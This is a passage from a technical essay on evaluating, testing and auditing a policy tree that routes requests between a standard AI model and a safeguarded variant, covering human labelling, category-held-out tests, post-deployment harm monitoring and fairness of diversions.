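Reviewers must label answers from both arms. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that PPI is biased by exactly the difference between the judge's average error on the labelled answers and on the answers it is meant to evaluate. If reviewers labelled only the standard model's answers, the provider would add the same 0.0068 to both arms, and the difference between them would remain the misleading −0.0016.

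Reviewers should see a random sample of the exchanges in each arm. If they saw only flagged exchanges, they could remove false alarms but would never find harm that the classifier missed. In the example, counting every unflagged exchange as harmless would give a reduction of 0.048. That happens to be enough to produce the right tree, but a variant would look safer than it is if the classifier missed most of its harmful answers.

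The provider can label risky groups at a higher rate if it records each exchange's probability of being labelled and weights each labelled exchange by the inverse of that probability. With the same 1,500 exchanges and 500 labels per arm, it could label all of the roughly 110 flagged exchanges and a random 390 of the others. This would reduce the standard error from 0.0108 to about 0.0098. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best labelling probabilities for a fixed budget, using past labels or an AI judge to predict people's answers. Its method then uses a separate random draw for each exchange to determine whether to request a label.

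Unequal labeling probabilities matter more when harm is rare. If the harm rates were a hundred times lower, labeling 500 of the standard model's answers at random would find an average of 0.4 harmful ones. Labeling mostly flagged exchanges would find more, but each unflagged exchange that a reviewer judged harmful would then carry a large weight. If it had a 1% chance of being labeled, it would count as 100 harmful exchanges.

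Reviewers can also bias the estimates by skipping exchanges. Suppose they skip half of the standard model's harmful answers because the content is disturbing, regardless of the classifier's verdict. Labels alone would then put the model's harm rate at 0.042 instead of 0.08. Plain PPI would give 0.072, which is closer because the classifier's verdicts on unlabelled exchanges still cover the kind of answer that reviewers avoided. The provider should record every skip and pass the exchange to another reviewer.

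If the selection isn't random, the provider has to model it. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) combine weights that make the labelled sample resemble the target population with a model that predicts human ratings partly from an AI judge's ratings. The estimate is valid if either part is accurate enough. In simulations based on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, they varied which conversations and raters entered the sample and how many raters dropped out. The method's 95% intervals contained the true average rating 86% of the time, compared with 1% for PPI++.

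The method still assumes that the recorded characteristics of raters and conversations explain the differences between the two samples. It can't correct for reviewers skipping exchanges for unrecorded reasons.

OTROPE deals with a related problem, in which the labels are for an older model's answers. It represents the meaning of each prompt and answer as a list of numbers, then gives more weight to labelled answers that resemble the new model's. On Chatbot Arena, its average error in estimating a model's win rate was 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 0.086 and 0.075 for PPI. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, its errors were 0.071 and 0.103.

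A provider that has just replaced its safeguarded variant could use this method for a first estimate, but errors of this size are too large for a decision that depends on a harm difference of 0.02. Xiang and colleagues also assume that answers with similar representations lead to similar judging errors. This assumption may fail if a warning in the answer changes the verdict but hardly changes the representation.

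### More labels or more traffic

More traffic helps less once labels are the bottleneck. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the variance of the best estimate without prior knowledge of the judge's error rates as

$$\frac{h(1-h)}{m}\left[1 - \frac{n}{n+m}\,\rho^2\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between label and verdict. Even with unlimited unlabelled traffic, the bracket can't fall below $1-\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.68 for the standard model but only 0.16 for the variant. Unlimited traffic would therefore reduce the standard error from 0.0108 to no less than 0.0090, while 500 more labels per arm would reduce it to 0.0082. More traffic is still useful for finding rare harmful exchanges to label.

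*Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* studies a similar choice, using data on cash grants to small businesses in India. Each owner's peers had ranked the owner's business prospects, and a targeting rule could use the average ranking. With assumed costs of $0.75 per owner and $0.25 per ranking, some spending on rankings was worthwhile even at the smallest budget, $600, where the best design used 480 owners with two rankings each. At $1,000, the best design used 571 owners with four rankings each. But the training data included only about 794 owners, and $600 was enough to pay for all of them without rankings, so the study couldn't test whether a much larger sample would have been better.

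The result applies only in part, because the rankings are a feature and not the outcome. A search can drop a poor feature, but it has to optimize the reward even when the reward is poor. The study could also compare designs by the owners' reported profits. A routing team has no such outcome data until it buys labels, so its case for measurement is stronger.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about what counts as harmful, so the provider has to decide whether a label should represent the majority view or the share of reviewers who would call the exchange harmful. If three in ten reviewers would call an exchange harmful, its label is 0 under the majority definition and 0.3 under the share definition. PPI works with either definition, while the Rogan-Gladen formula needs a yes-or-no outcome.

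To estimate the average share, it is best to have one randomly chosen reviewer per exchange. Suppose the provider can afford $B$ labels and gives each exchange $k$ reviewers. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the share varies between exchanges and $\sigma_w^2$ how much reviewers disagree about the same exchange. It is smallest at $k=1$. A majority verdict requires several reviewers, because a single label can't show what the majority would have decided. The provider should have several people label at least a small subset anyway to measure disagreement. The DICES sample that Guerdan and colleagues used had 25 ratings for each of 300 conversations.

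Adding reviewers averages out their individual differences but not a bias they share. If reviewers wrongly marked about 4% of the variant's harmless answers as harmful and made no other mistakes, the net gain from diverting unverified cyber requests would disappear. Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and each should see answers from both arms. They may still react to the variant's warnings, so their instructions should distinguish alarming language from usable help.

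### When there are too few labels

With few labels, a provider can estimate the harm rate more precisely by limiting which error rates it considers plausible for the judge. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the harm rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and keeps the latter two within ranges calculated from the labelled data. Shen and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe answers. Its mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Treating exchanges separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarcest, roughly the same reduction as 40% more labels would give.

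If the ranges are wrong, however, they introduce a bias that more data may not remove. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate matters $(1-h)/h$ times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or 49 times as much when the harm rate $h$ is 2%.

If the harm rates are still uncertain after labeling, the provider can report which classifier error rates would justify the tree. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and discarding combinations that couldn't have produced the measured rate. In the example, the classifier flags 7.48% of the variant's answers, so its false-positive rate on them can't be higher than that. The table shows the false-positive rate on the variant's answers above which diverting unverified cyber requests is the right choice, given an assumed sensitivity of 0.8 for the standard model and with both measured harm rates held fixed.

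| False-positive rate, standard model | Threshold if sensitivity for the variant is 0.8 | Threshold if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

If reviewers label 50 of the variant's answers as harmless and the classifier had flagged three of them, the 95% range for its false-positive rate is roughly 2% to 16%, which is too wide to support the tree. With 12 flags among 200 harmless answers, the range is about 3.5% to 10%. If the false-positive rate for the standard model is 1%, this narrower range supports diverting the group if the classifier's sensitivity is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6. A sample with 200 harmless answers would contain only about four harmful answers from the variant, too few to tell whether the sensitivity is 0.8 or 0.6. The provider should report that the tree depends on the assumed sensitivity, and look for more of the variant's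 harmful answers before buying more labels of harmless ones.

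## Testing the rule on new kinds of request

Human labels can show whether a tree reduces real harm, but only for the kinds of request in the sample. If the provider splits its records at random, the held-out half contains the same kinds of request as the half used to build the tree, so the test shows how the tree would do if future traffic resembled past traffic. But misuse changes, and a safeguard matters most when people try something new. A random split therefore cannot test how the tree handles *category shift*, the arrival of kinds of request that were absent from the training data.

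### How random splits flatter a classifier

Safety classifiers can perform worse on datasets left out of their training than tests with random splits suggest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Fomin measured *AUROC*, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One classifier reached 0.996 when the examples were split at random into training and test sets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it.

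The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source often revealed whether a prompt was malicious. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

Random splits can be even easier when the test set contains near-copies of training prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split in which 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy was 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from the training data.

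The drop is sometimes small. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did about as well on three of four unseen risk topics as it did after training on them. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. A provider can't tell in advance how much accuracy will drop on the next new topic.

### Holding out whole categories

The provider can imitate category shift by removing one category of harm from the training data, fitting the tree to the rest, and testing it on the missing category, then repeating this for each other category. The held-out data should include harmless requests on the same subject, such as ordinary debugging alongside malware, or the test can't detect needless diversions. Every other component that learns from data must also be trained without that category. If the tree splits on a risk score from a classifier trained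 on virology, removing virology from only the tree's data doesn't test the whole system on a new category.

The natural comparator for the result is the single model that would do best if it answered every request. An *in-sample comparator* is the model that does best on the test requests. An *honest comparator* is the model that did best on the training requests. A provider could have chosen only the honest comparator before seeing the test requests.

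The invented example has two categories, "cyber" and "other", so the test has two rounds. We assume the provider knows the true harm rates, to leave out noise. A tree fitted only to "other" requests sends everything to the standard model, so it fails to divert the unverified cyber requests. A tree fitted only to cyber requests diverts everyone who is unverified, which is a mistake for "other" requests. The table compares each rule with sending everything to the standard model.

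| Rule (invented example) | Change in value from cyber requests | Change in value from other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to the opposite category | 0 | −0.0068 | −0.0068 |
| Honest comparator | 0 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| In-sample comparator | +0.0030 | 0 | +0.0030 |

Under category shift, the tree beats the honest comparator by 0.0072 but loses to the in-sample comparator by 0.0098, so the choice of comparator determines whether the tree wins. With a random split, the choice would make no difference, because both comparators would be the standard model, which the tree would beat by 0.004.

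### The False Floors experiment

Bhatti and Vaddina measured this effect with real models in *False Floors* (2026). Their main dataset comes from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, and contains 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two AI judges scored every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. Every model answered every request, so there were no missing answers to estimate.

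For each model $i$, a simple statistical model used the words of a request $x$ to predict the probability $p_i(x)$ of a harmful answer. The router then chose the model with the lowest score

$$s_i(x) = \lambda\,p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p_i,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is model $i$'s average predicted harm. When $\lambda = 1$, the router relies entirely on its prediction for each request. When $\lambda = 0$, it sends everything to the model with the lowest average. Bhatti and Vaddina tuned $\lambda$ on the training data.

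The researchers divided the requests into five folds and kept each category within one fold. The router and the honest comparator learned from four folds and were tested on the fifth, while the in-sample comparator was whichever model did best on that fifth fold. The experiment covered 200 random pools of two models, 200 of three and 200 of five, and the full pool of 44. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers.

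| Rule | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample comparator | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Honest comparator | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Tuned router | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 8.2% |

The router appears to do worse than the in-sample comparator at every pool size. It does slightly better on average than the out-of-sample comparator, although the median difference is zero. In each test fold, at least one model in the full pool happened to give no harmful answers, so even a perfect router couldn't have beaten the in-sample comparator there.

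A companion experiment repeated the test with random splits. Choosing the comparator on the test data made its harm rate look only 0.003 to 0.030 lower, compared with 0.045 to 0.113 when whole categories were held out. The router's predictions were also much worse on held-out categories, with AUROC falling from 0.856 to 0.651. With random splits, the router could learn which models handled each category badly, and it beat even the comparator chosen on the test data, by an average of 0.015 to 0.036. Bhatti and Vaddina regard this as a legitimate advantage for a provider whose traffic stays the same.

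With categories held out, the tuned router almost always sent every request in a test fold to the same model. It used more than one model in only 0.5% of the two-model pools and in none of the larger ones, compared with 59% to 100% of pools under random splits. Nearly all of its small advantage over the honest comparator therefore came from choosing a different single model, based on predicted instead of observed harm. *RouterEval* (2025) describes the same collapse to one model in routers that aim for accuracy, and notes that such routers can still perform decently.

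Collapse is sensible when a router can't reliably predict which model is safer for a given request, because the model that is safer overall is then the better choice. But it isn't inevitable. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned $\lambda$ separately for each pool, the router occasionally used a second model and harm fell slightly.

### Why hindsight favours the comparator

An earlier paper, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), proves the direction of the bias for the gap between the best single model and an ideal router, which always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one. An evaluator who picks the best single model on the test sample tends to overestimate that model's performance and so underestimate the gap. If the evaluator picks the model using separate data, an ordinary confidence interval for the gap is valid again.

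Shihab and colleagues also measured how much of that possible gain practical routers achieve. With eight small models and four benchmarks, an ideal router would have been 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. The strongest practical router gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so routing on the text of a request can be difficult even without category shift.

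Bhatti and Vaddina derive a limit on the average harm-rate gap $C$ between the honest and in-sample comparators. With $k$ models, $m$ training requests and $n$ test requests,

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2m}} + 2\Delta.$$

The first term bounds the in-sample comparator's optimism, and the other two bound the honest comparator's regret. $\Delta$ is the largest change in any model's expected harm between the training and test categories. With two arms and 10,000 independent requests in each part, the first two terms total about 0.012. More data reduces them but doesn't affect $2\Delta$.

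The HELM results show this in pools of two models. With random splits, the honest comparator was the wrong choice about 6% of the time, and in those cases its harm rate was 0.04 too high on average. With categories held out, it was the wrong choice 21% of the time, and the average excess harm rate rose to 0.20.

### How far the result carries

Bhatti and Vaddina analysed seven safety datasets in this way and found a large effect on only one. The table gives their results for pairs of models. The last column shows the most that a perfect router could have reduced harm compared with the honest comparator.

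| Dataset | Hindsight advantage, groups held out | Hindsight advantage, random split | Possible gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, HarmBench requests | 0.0454 | 0.0026 | 0.0797 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.0076 | 0.0036 | 0.0192 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.0053 | 0.0002 | 0.0431 |
| HarmBench, grouped by attack method | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.0617 |
| HELM, XSTest requests | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 0.0084 |
| HELM, Simple Safety Tests | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | 0.0106 |
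| XSTest, human labels | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |

Only the first three rows passed the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. They had also predicted an advantage of at least 0.02 on AIR-Bench and found about a quarter of that. Several of the datasets share models or requests, so the seven tests aren't all independent.

Even the large result depends heavily on which requests are included and how answers are judged. Without the 100 copyright requests, the difference between held-out and random splits in two-model pools drops from 0.041 to 0.011. In the full pool, the hindsight advantage is 0.113 when either judge can mark an answer as harmful, but only 0.012 when the GPT judge decides alone. The direction of the effect is more stable, since holding out categories increased the advantage under each judge in pools of two, three and five models. All the datasets except the human-labelled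 XSTest rely on automated judges, and nobody measured how much harm those judges missed.

The routers also differ from policy trees in that they choose among unrelated models and minimise harm without any penalty for lost helpfulness. The missing penalty matters because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A safeguarded variant is probably less harmful than the standard model in every category, so harm alone would nearly always favour it. The better single arm changes between categories only because of the cost $c$, as it does in the invented example. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a provider should test its tree this way, but weak evidence of how large the effect will be.

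Routers designed for accuracy sometimes work well on new subjects. *LLM Router* (2026) compares routers trained only on science and engineering questions with routers trained on a broader mixture. On humanities and social science questions, six routers scored between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points lower with the narrower training. Safety routing may be harder because the new requests can come from people trying to get past the safeguards. People can also reword a request to influence which model answers it.

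### When one leaf is enough

The fair comparator is a policy tree of depth zero, which has a single leaf. A team should therefore fit trees of depth zero, one and two to the same training categories and compare them on the category left out. Bhatti and Vaddina also recommend reporting the in-sample comparator, labelled as a hindsight reference.

If the deeper tree doesn't beat the single leaf even on a random split, the team should use the single leaf. This happens in practice. Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation*, used a policy tree to choose among three letters encouraging immigrants in Zurich to apply for citizenship. They learned the tree from a first randomised wave and tried it on new people in a second. The tree raised applications more than sending everyone the same letter would have, but the difference wasn't statistically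 significant. A city that already has such a tree can use it with little effort. But somebody has to maintain a routing tree and explain its decisions, so a gain that small may not justify using one.

The choice is harder when the tree wins on familiar categories and loses on new ones. Suppose it gains $G_f$ per request on familiar traffic and $G_n$ on new kinds, which make up a share $q$ of future requests. It is worth using if

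$$(1-q)\,G_f + q\,G_n > 0.$$

In the invented example, the tree's gain over sending every request to the standard model is $G_f = 0.004$ on familiar kinds of request and $G_n = -0.0068$ on new kinds, as estimated by the category-held-out test. The tree is therefore better as long as new kinds make up less than about 37% of traffic. This is only a rough guide, because the test uses trees fitted to less data than the final one, and the next new category may not resemble any past one.

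Reading the final tree can also show how it would route a new kind of request. In the invented example, a new kind of biological misuse would get a "no" at the question about cybersecurity and go to the standard model, along with 80% of ordinary traffic, so the tree would handle that request no more safely than a single leaf would.

Routing by known subject may still capture most of the benefit of routing. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 models. The best single model got 29 questions wrong that at least one other model got right. Assigning one model to each of seven task types corrected 21 of those 29 errors. That figure is optimistic because Lee chose and scored the assignments on the same questions, and the method has no model assigned to a new task type. Lee also found that the best single model changed with the scoring rule, so a team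 should decide how to score harm before choosing a model to compare routing against.

Some methods account for possible shifts while searching for a rule. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses doubly robust scores to look for the rule with the best worst-case result over all populations within a set distance of the training data. But Adjaho and Christensen (2022) point out in *Externally Valid Policy Choice* that, with many common measures of distance, those populations can't include anyone with characteristics that were absent from the data. The measure they use allows this, and its radius is the largest change in the average treatment effect that the user wants to guard against.

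Adjaho and Christensen also show where a rule is fragile. In the worst case, the people who cross a dividing line are those near it for whom the treatment makes a large difference. If a tree diverts requests with risk scores above 0.8, the provider should look closely at those scoring just below 0.8. Adjaho and Christensen suggest using their method as a stress test for rules learned in the ordinary way. A provider can do a rough version by calculating how far each leaf's effect would have to change before the other arm became better. In the invented example, the harm reduction would have to fall from 0.06 to 0.02 for unverified cyber requests but rise only from 0.01 to 0.02 for verified ones, so the verified leaf needs closer monitoring.

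### Monitoring the tree after deployment

No test can hold out a category that doesn't exist yet, so the provider has to keep checking the tree while it is in use. The easiest check is to track the share of traffic that reaches each leaf, which requires no labels. If the provider in the invented example handles 10,000 requests a day, the share in the unverified cyber leaf should be about 10%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a day at 12% would need an explanation. Real traffic varies more because some accounts send many requests, so the provider should base the normal range on past weeks.

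Monitoring each leaf's share of traffic can miss new misuse that lands in a large leaf. Suppose a new kind of request makes up 0.5% of traffic, half of the standard model's answers to it are harmful, and the tree classifies it as non-cyber. The largest leaf would grow from 80.0% to 80.1% of traffic, a change nobody would notice, but its harm rate would rise from 5 to about 8 per 1,000.

Human labels can detect this rise, but a random sample from that leaf would need roughly 3,800 labels to have an 80% chance of showing it. Reviewers can find it much faster by also sampling the least familiar requests. To identify these, the provider can represent each request's meaning as a list of numbers and measure its distance from the nearest training requests. If all the new misuse fell within the most unfamiliar 2% of traffic, 100 labels from that slice would find about 12 harmful exchanges. A real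 measure of familiarity would be less accurate, so the provider still needs a smaller random sample from every leaf.

A weekly comparison of harm rates would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, designed an alarm that limits this risk however long the monitoring lasts. It estimates the harm rate in each period by prediction-powered inference and sounds when

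$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence limit on the average harm rate since monitoring began, $U_0$ is an upper limit on the original rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the provider will tolerate. The guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, but a poor classifier makes the alarm slower.

The long average can also delay the alarm. If harm in a leaf stays level for 50 weeks and then doubles, and $\varepsilon$ is half the original rate, the average won't pass the limit for another 50 weeks. The provider should restart the average regularly, perhaps every month, and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

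| Trigger | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A leaf's share stays outside its normal range for a week | a different mix of requests | label a sample from the leaf, then reweight the old data or refit |
| The harm alarm sounds for a leaf | new misuse, or a change in how an arm responds | use the safer arm for the leaf, replay its requests through both arms and refit |
| Unfamiliar requests become more common | a new category | label them by category and add them to the training data |
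| The provider replaces a model or changes the harm policy | the old scores no longer apply | collect new scores and refit before the change takes effect |

Reweighting is enough only if the effect of switching has stayed the same for each kind of request. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical treatment rules, recommends retraining or further analysis when outcomes themselves have changed. If retraining isn't possible, it advises using the rule only for the kinds of patient the trial gave strong evidence about.

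A routing team can follow the same advice by adding a default outside the tree. Requests that differ too much from the training data go to the safeguarded variant, and the tree handles the rest. If the default covers 2% of traffic, it reduces helpfulness by at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 per request, a tenth of what the tree gains in the invented example. If the variant halved the harm from the new misuse described above, the default would prevent 0.00125 harmful exchanges per request, about three times the loss in helpfulness.

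Sending unfamiliar requests to the safeguarded variant by default has weaknesses. The variant may be no safer on these requests, so the provider should replay a sample through both models. Some unfamiliar requests will also be harmless, such as those in less common languages or about new software, and their users would get weaker answers while the default applied. Once reviewers have labelled enough requests in a new category to estimate the net gain from switching, the provider should refit the tree and use the search to choose which model handles that category.

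## What an auditor can learn from the tree

Every refit produces a new tree, which someone outside the routing team may have to approve, such as an internal reviewer, a regulator or a large customer. They can read a depth-two tree in a minute, which nobody can do with a neural network, but they can learn only some of what they need from the printed rule.

### What reading can settle

In the invented example, the tree diverts a request if it concerns cybersecurity and the account holder hasn't verified their identity. An auditor can see that it never diverts requests from verified users or requests on other subjects, and that it doesn't use language, country or price plan. The auditor can also work out what would have changed a particular decision. An unverified user who asked about a network scanner would have kept the standard model if they had verified their identity, which is an explanation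 the user can act on.

Published policy trees can be equally easy to read. When places are capped, Bodory and colleagues' depth-two tree for the Medicaid lottery gives insurance to people aged 37 to 51, and to older people only if they live in a metropolitan area. A reader can see that it leaves out adults under 37. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) describes a tree for allocating subsidised health insurance that uses a card indicating poverty as one of its criteria. The paper notes that a policymaker probably wouldn't want to exclude people for holding the card, and could remove it from the features the search may use. A neural network could have relied on the card without anyone noticing.

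An auditor should also rerun the tree on the logged features and check that each request went where the tree would have sent it. Mismatches may reveal fixed rules for the most dangerous subjects, the default for unfamiliar requests, or manual overrides. These are part of the routing rule even though the printed tree doesn't include them.

### What the printed rule leaves out

An auditor can't tell from the tree alone whether the effect in a leaf is real. Rehill argues that researchers should check their assumptions at the level where they interpret the results, which for a tree means in each leaf. Few check them even for a whole dataset. Of the 133 applied papers in the review, 72 relied on adjusting for recorded characteristics, but only 23 tested overlap and 18 ran a placebo or similar test.

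A routing team can run a placebo test by comparing the arms on something neither model could have influenced, such as the risk score a request received before either model answered. In randomised data, the average difference should be close to zero in every leaf. A large difference means the arms received different kinds of request. The test can't detect a classifier that misjudges one arm's answers, so the auditor also needs human labels.

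Features can be as hard to interpret as effects. Suppose the tree splits on "cyber score above 0.7" instead of the subject of the request. The question is still short, but the score comes from a classifier nobody can read, and the auditor can't tell which requests score above 0.7. "Your score was too high" also gives the user nothing to act on. Some signals are even harder to put into words. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads Claude Opus 5's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and flags requests for further checking.

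The printed rule can also stay the same while its effect changes. A rule that said "if the biology classifier fires, use an Opus model" would have diverted far fewer requests after Anthropic retrained that classifier in August 2026. The auditor should therefore record the classifier's version, treat the tree as new whenever that version changes, and read a random sample of requests just above and just below each cut-off.

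### Who bears the burden

A tree can burden one group heavily even if none of its rules refer to that group. Suppose half the cyber requests in the invented example come from region A and half from region B. Verified accounts send 80% of the requests from region A but only 20% of those from region B, because the verification service rejects most of region B's local identity documents.

A *false diversion* is a diverted request to which the standard model would have given a harmless answer. With the harm rates in the example, the tree diverts 19% of harmless cyber requests from region A and 79% of those from region B. Most diversions are false even when the tree is right, because 92% of the standard model's answers to unverified cyber requests are harmless. The auditor should look for a large difference between groups.

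To measure each group's rate of false diversions, the provider can use requests that it randomly sent to the standard model, or replay held-out requests through that model. Reviewers label a sample of the answers from each group. For each group, the provider then calculates the share of requests with harmless answers that the tree would divert. It should not rely on classifier verdicts alone to decide which answers are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless answers more often in one language, those answers drop out of the calculation, and some false diversions in that language look justified.

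The provider should also estimate the net gain from switching for each group within a leaf. In the invented example, the unverified cyber leaf has an average gain of 0.04, which could combine a gain of 0.22 in region A with a loss of 0.005 in region B. Four-fifths of the diverted requests would then come from region B, where diversion lowers the rule's value. A tree that couldn't use region couldn't separate the two groups. Accepting region B's identity documents would be a better remedy than adding a split on region, because honest users could then verify their identity and move to the other leaf.

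Account status can cause the same problem in real systems. Teams that pass the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* can get adjusted safeguards, but a university laboratory can probably document its work more easily than a freelance security tester or a student can.

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, measured how much a tree's assignments depend on sensitive characteristics it shouldn't use, in this case gender and nationality. They studied 64,262 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, and the outcome was months of employment over the next 31 months. The last column of the table gives Cramér's V, which is 0 if assignments are unrelated to gender and nationality and 1 if the association is perfect.

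| Rule | Months employed | Association with gender and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best predicted programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that can use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that can't use them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fairness-adjusted tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |

Removing the sensitive characteristics left more than half of the association, because age, earnings and qualifications partly stand in for them. When the researchers looked only at employment in later months, the trees without gender and nationality were less fair than the trees with them.

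Bearth and colleagues built the adjusted tree by replacing each person's features with their rank within their own group. A split at the 33rd percentile of earnings is therefore a different amount in francs for Swiss men than for foreign women, and the tree has to split on gender and nationality first if its cut-offs are shown in francs. An auditor who only checked for forbidden attributes would reject the tree with the weakest association with gender and nationality and approve one with a much stronger association. A provider may still have legal reasons not to use group-specific cut-offs.

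The adjustment made the average outcome only very slightly worse, but there was little gain to lose, since even the best tree improved on assigning everyone to the computer course by only 0.04 months. Some people were affected much more. Compared with the tree that couldn't use the sensitive characteristics, the adjusted tree gave about 5% of people worse employment prospects and about 5% better ones.

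Bearth and colleagues aim for action fairness, meaning that groups have equal chances of each treatment. Value fairness concerns whether the outcomes are fair. Equal diversion rates would be a poor target for a router if one group sent more attacks. An auditor can account for this by comparing false diversions and lost helpfulness across groups.

### Different trees with almost equal value

The Swiss trees also show that rules with nearly the same value can treat people very differently. A small change in the data can therefore produce a different tree, as when Athey and Wager's depth-one tree switched between two unrelated questions.

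A later version of their paper, *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), adds that the depth-two tree used both of those questions, each for a different set of people. This suggests the shorter tree was unstable partly because one question couldn't describe the pattern. For each person, Athey and Wager calculated how many of the ten refitted trees gave the same assignment as the tree fitted to all the data. The depth-two trees with doubly robust scores were reasonably stable. With inverse-propensity scores, most of the refitted trees gave some people a different assignment than the tree fitted to all the data did. Any two refits shared eight-ninths of their data, so trees fitted to entirely new samples would probably differ more.

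A provider can measure instability before the audit.

1. Draw 200 resamples of the search data, picking whole accounts at random with replacement, and fit a tree to each.
2. Record how often each question appears and where each tree would send a fixed set of requests.
3. Bar each feature in the original tree in turn and repeat the search, to find out whether another feature can replace it.
4. List every tree found whose value is within two standard errors of the best, using the standard error of the difference between the two trees.

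With 10,000 search requests in the invented example, about 98% of the refitted trees would divert unverified cyber requests and about 18% would divert verified ones, averaged over possible datasets. The original search has a 10% chance of wrongly diverting verified requests. The rate is higher among refits because resampling adds noise to an already noisy sample. A rule that recurs across refits can still be wrong. If chance made verified requests appear to benefit from switching in the original data, most refits would repeat the mistake.

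Comparing trees by their decisions is more useful than comparing their questions, because trees with different questions can make the same decisions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) makes this distinction in its theory. To draw statistical conclusions about the best rule's value, it assumes that this rule outperforms, by some margin, any rule that decides differently for a meaningful share of people. A provider whose data contain near-ties can't simply assume that margin exists.

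In the invented example, the list of near-equal rules contains the best rule and a simpler one that diverts all cyber requests. Their true values differ by 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.0008. The simpler rule needs only one question, but it also diverts verified users. The data barely distinguish the two rules, so the provider has to justify its choice partly on other grounds, and an auditor can ask what those grounds were.

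Researchers call a collection of models that perform almost equally well a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *REALITrees* (2026) defines it for classification trees as all trees whose score, a combination of errors and size, is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) present methods for finding these sets. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) searches directly for a near-optimal tree under which a proposed decision would fail, without listing the trees. A routing team would have to adapt these tools, because they measure prediction errors instead of the reward from each arm.

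### Readable rules that people write

A provider can also write its tree by hand. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten tree with 85 nodes and 73 leaves that covers content moderation, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. The tree selects the policy for reviewing an AI agent's action, not the model that should answer. A small language model reads the descriptions at each node, picks a branch, and judges the action under the policy at the leaf. Operators can edit the tree's text without retraining the model.

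Using the tree, the model reached the correct leaf in 93.1% of 1,000 test cases. When it chose from a flat list of all 73 leaves instead, it was correct in 92.4%. The difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the tree makes routing more accurate, though it does make the policies easier to organise.

The editing experiments matter more for an audit. Hu and colleagues changed the categories or the tree, kept the model fixed, and checked whether its decisions changed to match.

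| Edit | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a category and name a fallback | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Reverse the order of the categories | 23 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Reverse the order of branches in the tree | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
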